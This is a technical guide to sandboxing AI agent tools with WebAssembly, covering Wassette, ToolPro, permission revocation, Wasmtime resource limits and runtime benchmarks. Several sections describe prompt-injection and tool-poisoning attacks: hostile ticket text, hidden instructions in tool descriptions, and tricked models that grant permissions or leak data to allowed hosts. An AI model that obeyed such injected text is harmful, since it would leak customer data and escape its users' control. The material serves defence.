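Suppose a support team wants its agent to look up customers' tickets. The user asks the agent to load a ticket component from a registry. Wassette downloads it, compiles it with Wasmtime and gives it a default policy with no access to files or the network. The user could then grant access with a policy like this:

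```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Ticket lookup"
permissions:
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "tickets.example.com"
  environment:
    allow:
      - key: "TICKET_API_KEY"
```

The sandbox blocks all other file and network access, as Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains for a similar policy. For each call, Wassette turns the policy into WASI settings, creates a new store and instance, runs the function and returns the result as JSON.

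The main drawback is that existing MCP servers have to be rewritten. They are complete programs that handle the protocol themselves, and according to Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*, their developers have to turn them into components. In *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin*, McDonald (2025) describes Wasmcp, which instead combines smaller components into a single component that is a whole MCP server. The smaller components can be written in different languages and remain isolated from each other. The code that handles MCP messages then also runs inside the sandbox, whereas in Wassette it is part of the trusted host.

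Wassette's development seems to have slowed. According to GitPedia's *Wassette* (2026), a copy of the project's README, the latest release as of 20 June 2026 was version 0.4.0, from February, and the README warned that the project was "not production ready yet". Wassette's *Changelog* (2026) shows that version 0.4.0 uses Wasmtime 38.0.4. The Bytecode Alliance released its April fixes, two of them for critical flaws, in Wasmtime 43.0.1, 42.0.2, 36.0.7 and 24.0.7, so Wassette 0.4.0 lacks them. Wassette's design is worth copying, but version 0.4.0 is not suitable for running untrusted components without a newer Wasmtime.

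### Programs that the model writes

Wassette runs tools written in advance, whereas in ToolPro the model writes a new program for each task. In *Beyond Static Endpoints*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed ToolPro mainly to save time. To change ten records, an agent normally has to make a call, wait for the reply and decide what to do next ten times. A program can do the same work in a loop.

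The model writes the program in Rust and sends it to the server, which rewrites it in a restricted form without threads, exceptions or unsafe memory operations. The server then compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it in Wasmtime. The program can't access files, the network or WASI functions. Its only host function is `CALL(e, a, eff)`, where `e` is the operation, `a` is its arguments and `eff` labels the operation as WRITE if it changes the service's data and READ if it doesn't. The host checks the label against its own list, so a program can't pass off a deletion as a READ.

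The labels matter most when a program fails halfway. Suppose it has to change ten notes and crashes after the third. The server repairs the program and runs it again from the beginning. The host has kept a log of completed WRITE calls, so it returns the saved results for the first three notes without contacting the service. It sends only the other seven changes. It always repeats READ calls, since repeating them does no harm. If the repaired program changes the arguments or order of the completed writes, the host stops using the log and the agent goes back to making one call at a time.

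Liu and colleagues tested ToolPro on three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for databases and MinIO for file storage. For each application they built a read-only task and a task that also wrote data, usually with ten calls. They also added four more realistic tasks with branches and related changes to several records. One of the four combined two services. In most tests the client was in Beijing, the server was in Sydney and the model was Qwen3-Max. They compared ToolPro with an agent that decided on and sent each call separately:

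| Realistic tasks | Time, one call at a time | Time, ToolPro | Accuracy, one call at a time | Accuracy, ToolPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks on one service | 30.16 s | 17.91 s | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| One task across two services | 52.68 s | 24.54 s | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the task that used two services, the client also sent 96.1% less data. The accuracy figures come from few attempts, since most results in the study are averages of five runs. When Liu and colleagues turned off the log of completed writes, the average time on the first three tasks rose from 17.92 to 21.45 seconds, and 3 of 15 runs fell back to separate calls.

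Writing and compiling a program takes time, so ToolPro first estimates whether it will pay off. For *N* calls, the time saved is

time saved = (*N* − 1) × (network delay + decision time) − build time

In the ten-call Memos task that wrote data, writing and compiling the program took about 12.7 seconds. To save time overall, each of the nine rounds it avoided had to take more than 1.4 seconds, which may not be the case on a fast network. With eight calls and a delay of one millisecond, ToolPro took 14.50 seconds when it made separate calls and 15.51 seconds when it wrote a program. With a delay of two seconds, it took 30.50 and 17.51 seconds, respectively.

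The study measured speed and accuracy but did not test attacks. The design should contain a hostile program well, but a WRITE label doesn't show whether a change is a good idea. For example, one of the Memos tasks changes who can see a set of notes, so an attacker who influenced the program could make it publish private notes through correctly labelled calls.

A prototype coding agent by Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, also runs only code that it has compiled to WebAssembly. It has no shell, but the model can read, write and edit files, compile Rust code and run the result in Wasmtime. It can also search Rust's public package index and download a library's source code. In one run, the agent used seven tool calls to write a program that printed the first ten primes, run it, add a line that printed their sum and run it again.

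Each program runs without network access and can use only the folders listed in the model's tool call. The log of tool calls therefore shows which folders each program could have changed. A shell agent's log shows only the command, which may have started other programs and accessed any file in the user's account.

However, the log doesn't prevent bad requests. The model chooses the folders, so hostile text could lead it to request the user's home folder. Monperrus points out that a supervising program could reject any folder outside the task's workspace, and an agent that reads untrusted text needs such a check. The file tools and the compiler run outside the sandbox. A Rust compiler can copy other files into the program it is building, as this agent does with library code, so the compiler should also have access only to the workspace. Monperrus writes that hostile text can at worst get code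 into the sandbox, but this is true only if all these limits are in place.

The agent works best with small libraries. It cannot handle libraries with build scripts, code-generating macros or many dependencies. In one case, it downloaded a JSON library, saw in the source that the library needed experimental compiler features, and chose another.

### Narrow functions or general WASI access

The Wassette policy above lets the ticket tool send any request to `tickets.example.com`, including one that deletes a ticket. A host with its own functions can offer much less. In WIT, the Component Model's language for interfaces, they might look like this:

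```wit
package example:support;

interface tickets {
  record ticket {
    subject: string,
    body: string,
  }
  get-ticket: func(id: u32) -> result<ticket, string>;
  draft-reply: func(id: u32, text: string) -> result<_, string>;
}
```

The guest can't delete a ticket because no function deletes tickets. It can't choose where a reply goes either, because `draft-reply` takes no email address. The host looks up the customer's address and saves the text as a draft for an employee to send. The host also records in the store which employee is using the agent, and refuses tickets that this employee may not see. If the guest supplied the employee's name as an argument, it could supply someone else's.

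Narrow functions take more work because someone has to write and test each one, and existing programs have to be changed to call them. WASI is the better choice for a document converter that needs access to one folder, because the converter can keep its normal file code. Narrow functions are worth the effort when a tool handles money, private records or an account with far more permissions than the tool needs.

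A single host function can grant broad access. ToolPro's `CALL` can run any operation on the server's list, and a function that accepts any SQL query may expose the whole database. The developer should judge a function by the most harmful request it would accept.

### One instance per call or one per session

Wassette creates a new instance for each call, which keeps one hostile ticket from affecting the next. But the tool can't remember anything between calls, so the host has to store any data the tool will need later. Servers built with Wasmcp can keep this session data in a key-value store outside the instance. Creating a new instance doesn't clear that store, so the host should keep each user's data separate and treat stored values as untrusted input.

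Willison's sandbox keeps one interpreter running because a data analysis often takes several steps. The model can load a table once and then use it in several scripts. But one bad script can affect all later ones. It might redefine a function that adds up prices, and the next script would get the wrong total without raising an error.

One session per task is a reasonable compromise. The host starts an interpreter when the user begins an analysis and discards it when the analysis ends, or earlier if it has to process text from an unknown source. Two users should never share a session, since either could read what the other left in memory.

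### Keeping passwords and keys in the host

Wassette stores secrets separately for each component, in files only the user's account can read. It passes the variables the policy allows into the guest's environment. A calendar tool therefore can't read the ticket tool's key, but the ticket tool has its own key in memory. That tool could write the key into a ticket comment or include it in its answer to the model, and the key might then end up in a log.

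With `get-ticket`, the host can keep the key and add it to the request. A malicious guest can still use the key's access, but only through that function and only while the guest is running. If the guest holds the key, an attacker who obtains it can use it from another computer months later. Mini Me, a small agent that k33g (2026) describes in *One day, one feature*, gives its WebAssembly tools no environment variables or network access. This suits tools that only work with text or files. Mini Me uses wazero, so its users should check that their version has the path rules that wazero lacked in 2024.

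If an existing program with its own network code needs a key, the user should create a read-only one that expires soon, so that a stolen copy is of little use.

### Malicious packages and what a signature proves

If the host also offered a function to close tickets, the sandbox would let a malicious tool close all of them. The host can limit the damage by allowing only a few changes per task, making them reversible and asking an employee to confirm anything it can't undo.

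Signatures help users decide which packages to trust with such permissions. A publisher signs a component with a tool such as Cosign or Notation, and anyone can then check who signed it and whether it has changed since. This protects users if an attacker breaks into the registry and replaces the file. It doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or someone added malicious code before signing, as a trusted contributor could have done with XZ.

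Microsoft's documentation lists signature verification as a design goal for Wassette and signed policies as future work. A careful user should verify a component separately and then load that exact file from disk. Loading it again from the registry under a name ending in `:latest`, as Microsoft's examples do, could fetch a different file, because the publisher can change what that name refers to.

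A malicious component can do harm before it runs. Wassette can turn the documentation inside a component into the tool description that the model reads. A publisher could hide an instruction there, such as an order to send every customer's details to this tool first. This attack is usually called "tool poisoning", and Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* (2025) lists it among the main threats to MCP systems. Reviewers therefore need to read the descriptions as well as the code, and check both again after each update.

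### Hostile text and trusted tools

A tool with no malicious code can also cause harm if an attacker tricks the model into misusing it. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model was only supposed to read. For example, a customer might write in a ticket that the assistant should look up another customer's order and include it in the reply. The model has permission to call both the lookup and reply functions, so the sandbox treats both calls as ordinary. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reports that data leaks have already occurred in systems that use MCP and agents.

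The host shouldn't rely on the model to recognise such text. The host can instead take important arguments from a source that the attacker doesn't control. In this case, the employee has opened ticket 4921, so the host allows access only to that customer's orders until the employee opens another ticket. If a person has to approve an action, the dialog should show the actual recipient and text, because a question such as "Allow the ticket tool?" doesn't tell the employee what they are approving.

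The most dangerous tool to expose to a tricked model is one that changes permissions. Wassette offers such tools over MCP by default, including `grant-network-permission` and `grant-storage-permission`. In Microsoft's demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the assistant asks for confirmation before granting access to that website. This is convenient, but its safety depends on the confirmation. If the user has set the client to approve all tool calls, hostile text could make the model grant a component access to both private files and an attacker's server. Microsoft also says users may sometimes need to tell the model to fix permission errors, which could lead it to grant whatever permission is missing.

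Wassette's `--disable-builtin-tools` option removes these tools from the model's list. An administrator can then grant permissions from the command line before the server starts. Anyone whose agent reads email, web pages or tickets should use this option.

### Data sent to an allowed address

Microsoft says that Wassette's network rules would make it difficult for an attacker to extract data even from a malicious tool. That is true if the attacker can't read what arrives at the allowed address. But anyone can open an account on many popular services. If a policy allows `api.github.com`, a tool can post private data to the attacker's GitHub project as easily as to the user's own, because the host name is the same for both.

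A custom host function can fix the account and project as well as the address. Developers can also separate access to private data from access to the network by using two tools. One reads the customer records and has no network access, while the other fetches public web pages and never receives customer data. The agent connects the two, so the host must also control what passes from the first tool to the second. Otherwise a tricked model could copy a customer's name into a web address, and the request would leak it.

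### Output that carries instructions

Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads. A tool that fetches web pages may work perfectly and still return a page with hidden instructions. Checking the component's code doesn't help, because the attacker controls only the page.

A typed interface can reduce this risk. A tool that can return only a number, a date or one of five fixed categories cannot return a sentence of instructions. ToolPro offers similar protection because a program can sort through a hundred records inside the sandbox and return only the result. Malicious instructions in a record then reach the model only if the program includes them in that result or in an error message.

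Many tools have to return free text, and the host can't filter out every possible instruction in it. The host can instead restrict what the model can do after reading the text. For example, after the agent reads an unknown web page, the host can withdraw the functions that send messages or change data until the user approves a specific action. The agent can still summarise the page, but it can't follow a hidden instruction to email the customer list because the function isn't available.

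### Grants that outlive their task

Wassette saves its policies and restores them when the server restarts. If a user allows a tool to contact a website for one summary, the tool can still contact it next week. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents Portico, a program that sits between the model and its tools and withdraws permissions when they are no longer needed.

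In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over to `src/serialization.py`. At first it can use only the API file, its test file and the test command. A written contract for the task lets the agent request the second file when needed. When it does, Portico issues temporary handles for reading and writing the file. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the handles, and any later call that uses them fails. Portico refuses requests for `notes/packaging.md` throughout, because the contract doesn't include that file.

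Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. Afterwards, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test with outdated write permissions, Portico blocked all six forbidden changes, while the other version allowed them. The experiments show that withdrawing permissions works and did not interfere with these tasks, but many of the attempts were scripted, so the results don't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

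Someone also has to write a contract for each task and define when each permission ends. Withdrawing read access through Portico does not erase what the model has already read. If a file contained a password, the host should block the functions that could send the password out.

Wassette has commands to revoke one permission or reset them all, and a host could run them automatically at the end of each task. Because Wassette creates a new instance for every call, the change should apply from the next call. Revoking permissions from a long-lived instance is harder, because the guest may already hold an open handle to a folder. The simplest solution is to end the instance. Custom host functions can instead check on every call whether the permission is still valid. If several calls run at once, the host has to check immediately before the action, or a call it approved a moment earlier may still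 go through.

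## Limiting processor time, memory and work done by the host

A guest can do damage without opening a file or a network connection. This complete module has no imports, but its only function never returns:

```
(module (func (export "run") (loop (br 0))))
```

Permissions control what a guest can reach but not how much it uses, so the host needs separate limits on time, memory and its own work. Without a time limit, a call to `run` blocks the calling thread forever if the guest never returns. A guest could also keep growing its linear memory until the machine runs out, or repeat a request that takes little work to make but a lot of work for the host to answer.

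### Fuel

Fuel limits how much work a guest can do. When a host turns it on, Wasmtime's compiler adds code that counts instructions as the guest runs, and the guest traps when the fuel runs out. According to Wasmtime's guide to stores, most instructions use one unit, and a few, such as `nop` and `block`, use none. If each pass through a loop uses 5 units, 10,000 units allow 2,000 passes. A store starts with no fuel, so the guest traps immediately unless the host adds some.

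Updating the fuel counter after every instruction would be slow. When a user suggested adding up the cost of several instructions before each update, Crichton replied that Wasmtime probably did this already (Bytecode Alliance, *Stream*, 2025). The count may be wrong after a trap, so a service that bills customers by fuel shouldn't rely on it in that case.

A program given the same input and fuel always stops at the same place if nothing else varies. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* lists what else a host has to keep the same between runs, including clocks, files and the exact bits of "not a number" results in floating-point arithmetic.

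The database ClickHouse lets users add functions written in WebAssembly. According to its documentation, each execution has a default budget of about 102 million units (100,000 × 1,024). If each unit is one instruction and the processor runs about a billion instructions per second, that budget lasts about a tenth of a second.

### Epochs

An epoch is a tick of a counter that all guests in an engine share. A host thread might advance the counter every 10 milliseconds and give a guest a deadline 25 ticks away. The compiled code compares the counter with the deadline at the start of each function and each time a loop repeats. The guest can't skip these checks. Once the deadline passes, the guest traps by default, but the host can instead pause it or extend the deadline.

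The first tick may come just after the guest starts, so a deadline of 25 ticks allows between 240 and 250 milliseconds. Epochs measure real time, including any time the operating system spends running other programs. A tool that normally finishes in time could therefore miss its deadline on a busy machine.

A single instruction can also take a long time. Wasmtime checks the epoch only once for `memory.copy`, before the copying starts. Its guide to engine settings gives the extreme case of a guest that can't be interrupted while it copies 128 GiB. A memory cap fixes this, since copying 64 MiB takes only a few milliseconds on a typical machine.

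| | Fuel | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the same place each time | Yes, if nothing else varies | No |
| Measures | Instructions, at prices the host can change | Ticks of real time |
| Large copies | The host can charge per byte | One check before the copy |
| Overhead | Higher than epochs, with a speed difference of up to 2–3 times in some measurements | About 10%, or 14.4% in one benchmark |

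The 10% figure comes from Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, and the 14.4% figure from a test that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine as a guest. Wasmtime's developers are working on a faster method, in which the host makes a page of memory inaccessible so that the guest faults at its next check. It added 2.8% overhead in the same test but is not finished.

Epochs are the better choice for most plugins and agent tools. Fuel is worth its overhead when a given input must always succeed or always fail, for example when several computers have to agree on a result.

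### Time-outs around host calls

Neither method limits the time a guest spends waiting for a host function. A guest that calls a WASI function to sleep for a year runs no instructions during that time, so it uses no fuel and reaches no epoch check.

The usual solution is to run the guest asynchronously and put a timer around the whole call. When a host function has to wait, it hands control back to the host's event loop, which can cancel the call when the timer expires. A guest in an endless loop never hands back control by itself, so the host should also use epochs to make it pause at every tick.

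The timer can't interrupt a host function that blocks its thread. The `post_total` function in the CSV example uses a blocking HTTP client, so the developer has to either set a time limit on the client or make the function asynchronous.

### Memory, tables, instances and stack

By default, Wasmtime limits a linear memory only by the maximum set in the module, so a 32-bit memory can grow to as much as 4 GiB. The host can set a lower cap through a limiter, which Wasmtime calls whenever a guest tries to grow its memory. If the limiter rejects the growth, the `memory.grow` instruction returns −1 and the guest continues. Many programs then stop with an error of their own. The host can instead make the guest trap immediately, which makes the cause easier to find.

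The cap applies to each memory separately. According to Wasmtime's *limits.rs*, a store may hold up to 10,000 each of memories, tables and instances by default, so a cap of 64 MiB does little to limit total memory unless the host also limits the number of memories. Tables need a cap too, because each element takes up the space of a pointer, which is 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. The limiter doesn't cover shared memories or the host's own data about the guest. It also has no effect on memory the guest already has, so the host should install it before creating the instance.

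A server that runs many guests also needs a limit on their total memory. Wasmtime's pooling allocator reserves space for guests in advance, and *PoolingAllocationConfig* gives a default maximum of 1,000 instances at once. At 64 MiB each, these instances could use 62.5 GiB.

**Stack limits** stop runaway recursion. A guest in Wasmtime gets 512 KiB of stack by default and traps when it needs more. The host has to make sure that its thread has that much left, because running out of the thread's stack usually aborts the whole process. Asynchronous calls get a separate stack of 2 MiB, which leaves 1.5 MiB for host functions. Raising the guest's share to nearly 2 MiB would leave host functions so little stack that they could crash the host.

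### The February 2026 advisory

Until February 2026, a guest could stay within all these limits and still exhaust the host's memory through WASI. OSV's *Wasmtime WASI implementations are vulnerable to guest-controlled resource exhaustion* (2026) reports that guests could open any number of handles, make the host allocate buffers of any size, and pass it huge strings or lists to copy. A list of strings can make the host copy far more data than the guest holds. Such guests could slow or crash the host.

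The fix added four limits:

| Limit | Command-line option | Default since version 42.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Handles a guest can hold | `-Smax-resources` | 1 million |
| Data copied to the host in one call ("host-call fuel") | `-Shostcall-fuel` | 128 MiB |
| Random data per request | `-Smax-random-size` | 64 MiB |
| HTTP headers per request or response | `-Smax-http-fields-size` | 32 KiB |

The entry from the US standards agency NIST links to the library settings for the first three: `set_max_capacity`, `set_hostcall_fuel` and `max_random_size`.

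Wasmtime versions 24.0.6, 36.0.6, 40.0.4 and 41.0.4 also contain the new limits, but their defaults are very high, such as 2 GiB, to avoid breaking existing programs. A host updated to one of these versions stays exposed until someone lowers the limits. Wassette 0.4.0 uses Wasmtime 38.0.4, which doesn't have these limits.

RustSec's *Guest-controlled resource exhaustion in WASI implementations* (2026) scores the flaw 6.9 out of 10 (medium), because it lets a guest crash the host but not read or change its data. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* (Crichton, 2026) lists two other flaws fixed the same day. One could crash a host when it discarded an asynchronous call, which is what a time-out does.

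Host-call fuel resets with every call, according to a note from the Bytecode Alliance. A guest can therefore send 100 MiB repeatedly, so a host function that stores what it receives needs to keep its own running total. Host functions for plain modules, such as `log`, need their own limit on length. In March 2026, Crichton also proposed counting data that guests stream to each other, since it passes through the host (Bytecode Alliance, *Stream*, 2026).

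### Measured attacks on disks and networks

None of these limits covers disk or network bandwidth. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the source code of Wasmtime 24.0.0 and Wasmer 4.3.2 to find which system calls a guest can trigger. It then measures how fast another program on the same machine can read and write files while guests make such calls continuously. The test machine had an eight-core Intel processor, 16 GB of memory and a 1 TB hard disk.

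| What the guest did | Read and write speed with Wasmtime (MB/s) | Read and write speed with Wasmer (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No guest running | 456.36 and 237.50 | 456.36 and 237.50 |
| Forced file changes onto the disk | 27.76 and 0.10 | 7.73 and 3.82 |
| Created and deleted files | 6.48 and 4.08 | 8.03 and 4.59 |
| Read files in large chunks | 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

A limit on processor time would not have caught these guests. The one that created and deleted files used at most 5% of a processor. Some of the work also happened in the kernel. When a guest in Wasmtime forced changes to be written to disk, processor use was about 10% for its own process and about 25% for the whole system.

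Yu and colleagues found that a guest in Wasmer that sent large TCP packets cut another program's upload speed from 874.90 to 61.79 megabits per second. They did not test network attacks on Wasmtime. They also gave a guest in Wasmtime access to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its device files, and it cut the system's supply of random numbers by 92%. A guest with this access could also use up the terminals that new remote logins need, so no plugin should have it.

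The disk figures would probably be less extreme on a solid-state drive, which handles competing requests much better than a hard disk. A native program with the same access could also slow the disk, so the problem is more a lack of limits than a fault in WebAssembly. Yu and colleagues recommend Linux control groups (cgroups), which limit a process's use of processors, disks and networks, and the XFS file system, which can cap disk space and the number of files. They warn that cgroups miss some of the work done in the kernel. If a tool needs only one file, the host can avoid most of the problem by reading the file and passing its contents to the tool.

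### Controls in Wasmer and WasmEdge

| Control | Wasmer | WasmEdge |
|---|---|---|
| Counting instructions | Metering, which works much like fuel | `--gas-limit` |
| Limiting real time | Run the guest in a process that the host can kill | `--time-limit`, in milliseconds |
| Memory | Custom "tunables" in the host program | `--memory-page-limit`, in pages of 64 KiB |
| Tables and instances | Tunables for tables, and the host's own count of instances | The host's own checks |
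| Stack | `--stack-size` | A limit on the host process |
| Handles and data sent to the host | Checks in host functions, and a memory limit on the process | The same |

Tunables are the code Wasmer uses to create memories and tables. An older Wasmer example, copied in git.mii.dev's *tunables limit memory*, lowers each memory's maximum before passing the request to the normal code. WasmEdge's time limit may not stop a module compiled in advance unless it was compiled with the `--interruptible` option. Wasmtime has the most complete controls of the three, but running Wasmer or WasmEdge in a process with operating system limits can fill many of their gaps.

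### Limits for a small tool

If a tool normally takes 50 milliseconds, a limit of 250 milliseconds allows for slowdowns on a busy machine, and a user will hardly notice the delay if the tool hangs. If the tool calls a web service, the limit must also allow for the service's slowest normal reply.

Memory needs a similar margin because programs often enlarge an array by copying it into one twice the size. A 16 MiB array that grows to 32 MiB briefly needs 48 MiB, so 64 MiB is a sensible cap. A server with 4 GiB available for plugins can then run at most 64 copies at once, or slightly fewer if the host's own data must fit in the same memory.

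In a host program that uses Wasmtime's asynchronous calls, the main settings look like this. The engine needs `epoch_interruption(true)`, and `limits` is a field in the store's data:

```rust
let ticker = engine.clone();
std::thread::spawn(move || loop {
    std::thread::sleep(Duration::from_millis(10));
    ticker.increment_epoch();
});

state.limits = StoreLimitsBuilder::new()
    .memory_size(64 << 20)
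    .memories(1)
    .tables(1)
    .table_elements(10_000)
    .instances(1)
    .build();
let mut store = Store::new(&engine, state);
store.limiter(|s| &mut s.limits);
store.set_hostcall_fuel(4 << 20);
store.set_epoch_deadline(1);
store.epoch_deadline_async_yield_and_update(1);

// After creating the instance and looking up its function `run`:
tokio::time::timeout(
    Duration::from_millis(250),
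    run.call_async(&mut store, ()),
).await??;
```

The guest pauses every 10 milliseconds so that the timer can stop it. The table uses at most 80 KB. In one call, the tool can pass 4 MiB to the host, a fifth of the tool's normal memory. A component often contains several modules and may need more than one instance, memory or table. The default stack of 512 KiB is enough for most tools. A thousand handles and 64 KiB of random data per request are also plenty, since that much data can supply 2,048 keys of 32 bytes.

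These numbers are only a starting point. The developer should measure the tool on its largest realistic input and raise any limit the tool comes close to.

The same tool on Wasmtime's command line would need:

```
wasmtime run -W timeout=250ms,max-memory-size=67108864,max-memories=1 \
  -S max-resources=1000,hostcall-fuel=4194304,max-random-size=65536 tool.wasm
```

### Exhaustion tests

Each test uses a small guest that deliberately breaks one limit:

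| Test | Failure it should produce |
|---|---|
| Loop forever | A time-out after about 250 milliseconds, or an out-of-fuel trap if the host uses fuel |
| Sleep for an hour in a host function | The same time-out |
| Keep growing memory | `memory.grow` returns −1 at the 64 MiB cap, or the guest traps if the host chose that setting |
| Call a function from itself without end | A stack overflow trap |
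| Request 1 GiB of random data or pass the host a 100 MiB string | An error, with almost no change in the host's memory use |
| Load a module that starts with 1 GiB of memory | An error when the host creates the instance |
| Load a 500 MiB module file | The host refuses the file before compiling it |

The host needs its own check against slow compilation because Wasmtime's developers don't treat a hang during compilation as a vulnerability. Limiting module files to 10 MiB would suit most small tools, though a Python interpreter may need more. A small file can still be slow to compile, so a host that accepts modules from strangers should compile them in a separate process with its own time and memory limits.

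After each test, the host should run the real tool again and check that it returns the right answer. The guest is expected to trap, but if the host process crashes or its memory use stays high, the limit has failed. The tests should also run several hostile guests at once, since ten guests that each stay within 64 MiB can still use 640 MiB together.

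## Measuring start-up time and running speed

The 250-millisecond limit in the example above covers only the call to `run`. The host compiles the module and creates an instance before that call, and the user waits for those steps too. Anyone comparing WebAssembly with a container or a native program should measure five costs separately, because a fix for one often does nothing for the others:

| Cost | When it arises | What makes it larger |
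|---|---|---|
| Compiling the module | Once per module, possibly at build time | More code, or a more thorough compiler |
| Creating an instance | Once per instance | A large initial memory, many imports |
| Crossing between host and guest | On every call between them | More data to copy |
| Running the code | While the guest computes | Weaker optimisation |
| Holding memory | While the runtime or instance exists | The engine, compiled code and linear memory |

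### Interpreters and compilers

An interpreter reads and executes WebAssembly instructions one at a time. The guest can start almost immediately, but long calculations are slow because the interpreter repeats this work on every pass through a loop. Interpreters are most useful on small devices without room for a compiler. Wasmtime's interpreter, Pulley, runs its own intermediate bytecode and has supported such devices since mid-2024, according to *treVM* (2026).

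A baseline compiler produces machine code in a single quick pass. Wasmtime's baseline compiler, Winch, replaces each WebAssembly instruction with a fixed sequence of machine instructions and does no optimisation. An optimising compiler takes longer because it looks for improvements across a whole function, such as keeping a value in a processor register instead of storing and reloading it.

Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, optimises code but still compiles fairly quickly. LLVM, which WasmEdge uses, takes longer to compile but produces faster code. *Kirin* (Bauer, Werner and Borges, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which Cranelift compiled around ten times faster than LLVM, but its code ran about 14% slower. Both compilers have changed since then, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

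Compilation time matters most when strangers can submit modules. The blockchain NEAR compiles each smart contract when someone deploys it, and must finish within a block time of 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. According to Near One's *replacing nears contract vm with wasmtime* (2026), moving to Wasmtime made contracts run faster but take 20 times as long to compile, so an attacker might slow the network by deploying contracts that are especially slow to compile. A plugin host has a similar problem if it compiles uploads while other users wait.

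### Precompiled files and why they need trust

The host can avoid most of this delay by compiling modules in advance. Hex's *Precompiled modules*, part of the guide to an Erlang library for Wasmtime, reports that Wasmtime takes about 350 milliseconds to compile a 30 MB module containing CPython but 4 milliseconds to load the compiled version. Precompiled code can also save memory, because the operating system loads only the parts of the file that the guest runs. A host that loads only precompiled modules can leave out the compiler, which shrinks the Erlang library from 25 MB to 4 MB.

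If the module will run on a different machine, the developer should tell the compiler which processor features that machine has. Otherwise the code may not use that machine's faster vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

A precompiled file is native code, and **loading one from an untrusted source gives its author control of the host process**. Wasmtime checks that the file matches its own version and the processor, but it can't fully check the machine code. Wasmtime's *Pre-Compiling and Cross-Compiling WebAssembly Programs* warns that untrusted files lead to "arbitrary code execution vulnerabilities". The bounds checks and permissions described earlier offer no protection, because a malicious file can leave them out.

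A host should therefore accept only ordinary `.wasm` files from plugin authors and registries, and compile them itself. It should also keep the compiled files outside every folder that a guest can write to. The caching example in Hex's guide saves each compiled file beside the original. If a guest had write access to that folder, it could replace the compiled file and escape the sandbox the next time the host loaded it.

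Precompiled files stop working when the Wasmtime version changes. Hosts with a cache usually recompile automatically, so the first call after an update may be slow unless the update process compiles the modules in advance.

If a host can't compile in advance, Wasmtime recommends its built-in cache, Winch and compiling on several processor cores at once.

### Creating instances faster

Each new instance needs fresh memory and tables, even if its module is already compiled. Wasmtime's pooling allocator can provide these faster because it reserves the space in advance. It tries to give a module the same slot as before, so some of the setup is already in place.

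Wasmtime can also use copy-on-write memory to avoid copying a module's initial data for each instance. If an interpreter starts with 10 MB of fixed data, all its instances share one copy, and the operating system makes a private copy of a page only when an instance changes it. The host can also match the module's imports to host functions once and reuse the result, which Wasmtime calls an `InstancePre`.

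These settings don't shorten the program's own preparation, such as loading a dictionary. The tool Wizer can run that preparation once and save the resulting state as a new module. In a Bytecode Alliance (2024) discussion, Crichton suggested combining Wizer with pooling and copy-on-write memory. Every instance then starts from the same saved state, so the preparation must not create anything that should be unique or secret, such as a random seed for generating keys.

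### Calls between host and guest

Zeng (2024), in *overhead of calling an exported function*, measured about 23 nanoseconds for a call from the host to a guest function that did nothing. Crichton confirmed that about 20 nanoseconds was normal for Wasmtime at the time. A million such calls would add about 20 milliseconds. This overhead is too much for a tool that makes a separate call for every character in a long document, but it hardly matters for one that receives the whole document at once.

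Copying data can take much longer than the call itself. Renner (2025), in *High Overhead for Wasm Import Call Despite AOT Compilation*, found that each call from a guest to a host function took about 2 microseconds, compared with an expected overhead of about 10 nanoseconds. Converting a fairly large data structure caused the delay. Zeng planned to reuse the guest memory that held the input or to send more data in each call, either of which would reduce the number of calls needed to allocate and free memory.

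### The libsodium benchmark

In June 2026 the developer Frank Denis tested whether runtimes were getting faster and published the results in *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026*. Denis compiled the test suite of libsodium, a cryptography library written in C, to native code and WebAssembly, then ran the WebAssembly versions on runtime releases from around June of 2024, 2025 and 2026. All tests used one AMD laptop processor, capped at 2 GHz so that changes in clock speed would not distort the results.

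For each test, Denis divided the WebAssembly time by the native time, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. This average suits ratios. If one test takes twice as long as native and another takes eight times as long, the mean is four.

On plain WebAssembly, Wasmtime improved from 2.67 times native time in 2024 to 2.54 in 2025 and 2.41 in 2026. The 2026 releases compare as follows:

| Runtime | Without wide arithmetic | With wide arithmetic |
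|---|---|---|
| WasmEdge 0.17.0, compiled in advance | 1.74 | No complete result |
| Wasmer 7.1.0 | 2.08 | 1.33 |
| Wasmtime 46.0.0 | 2.41 | 1.46 |
| wazero 1.12.0 | 4.72 | No complete result |
| Node.js 26.3.1 | 7.95 | No complete result |

Wasmer was fastest overall when each runtime used the best version it could run. Its lead came from wide arithmetic, a proposed set of WebAssembly instructions. Cryptographic code often multiplies very large numbers in 64-bit pieces, and the product of two pieces can have 128 bits. Common processors have instructions that produce the whole product, but plain WebAssembly keeps only the lower 64 bits, so a program has to build the rest from smaller multiplications. The proposed instructions return all 128 bits, and they cut Wasmtime's time by 39% and Wasmer's by 36%.

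WasmEdge did well on plain WebAssembly, but it looked extremely slow in Denis's first test because version 0.17.0 interpreted the modules even though Denis had compiled them in advance. The option `--run-mode=aot` fixed this, and it is the first thing to check when WasmEdge gives a surprisingly bad result.

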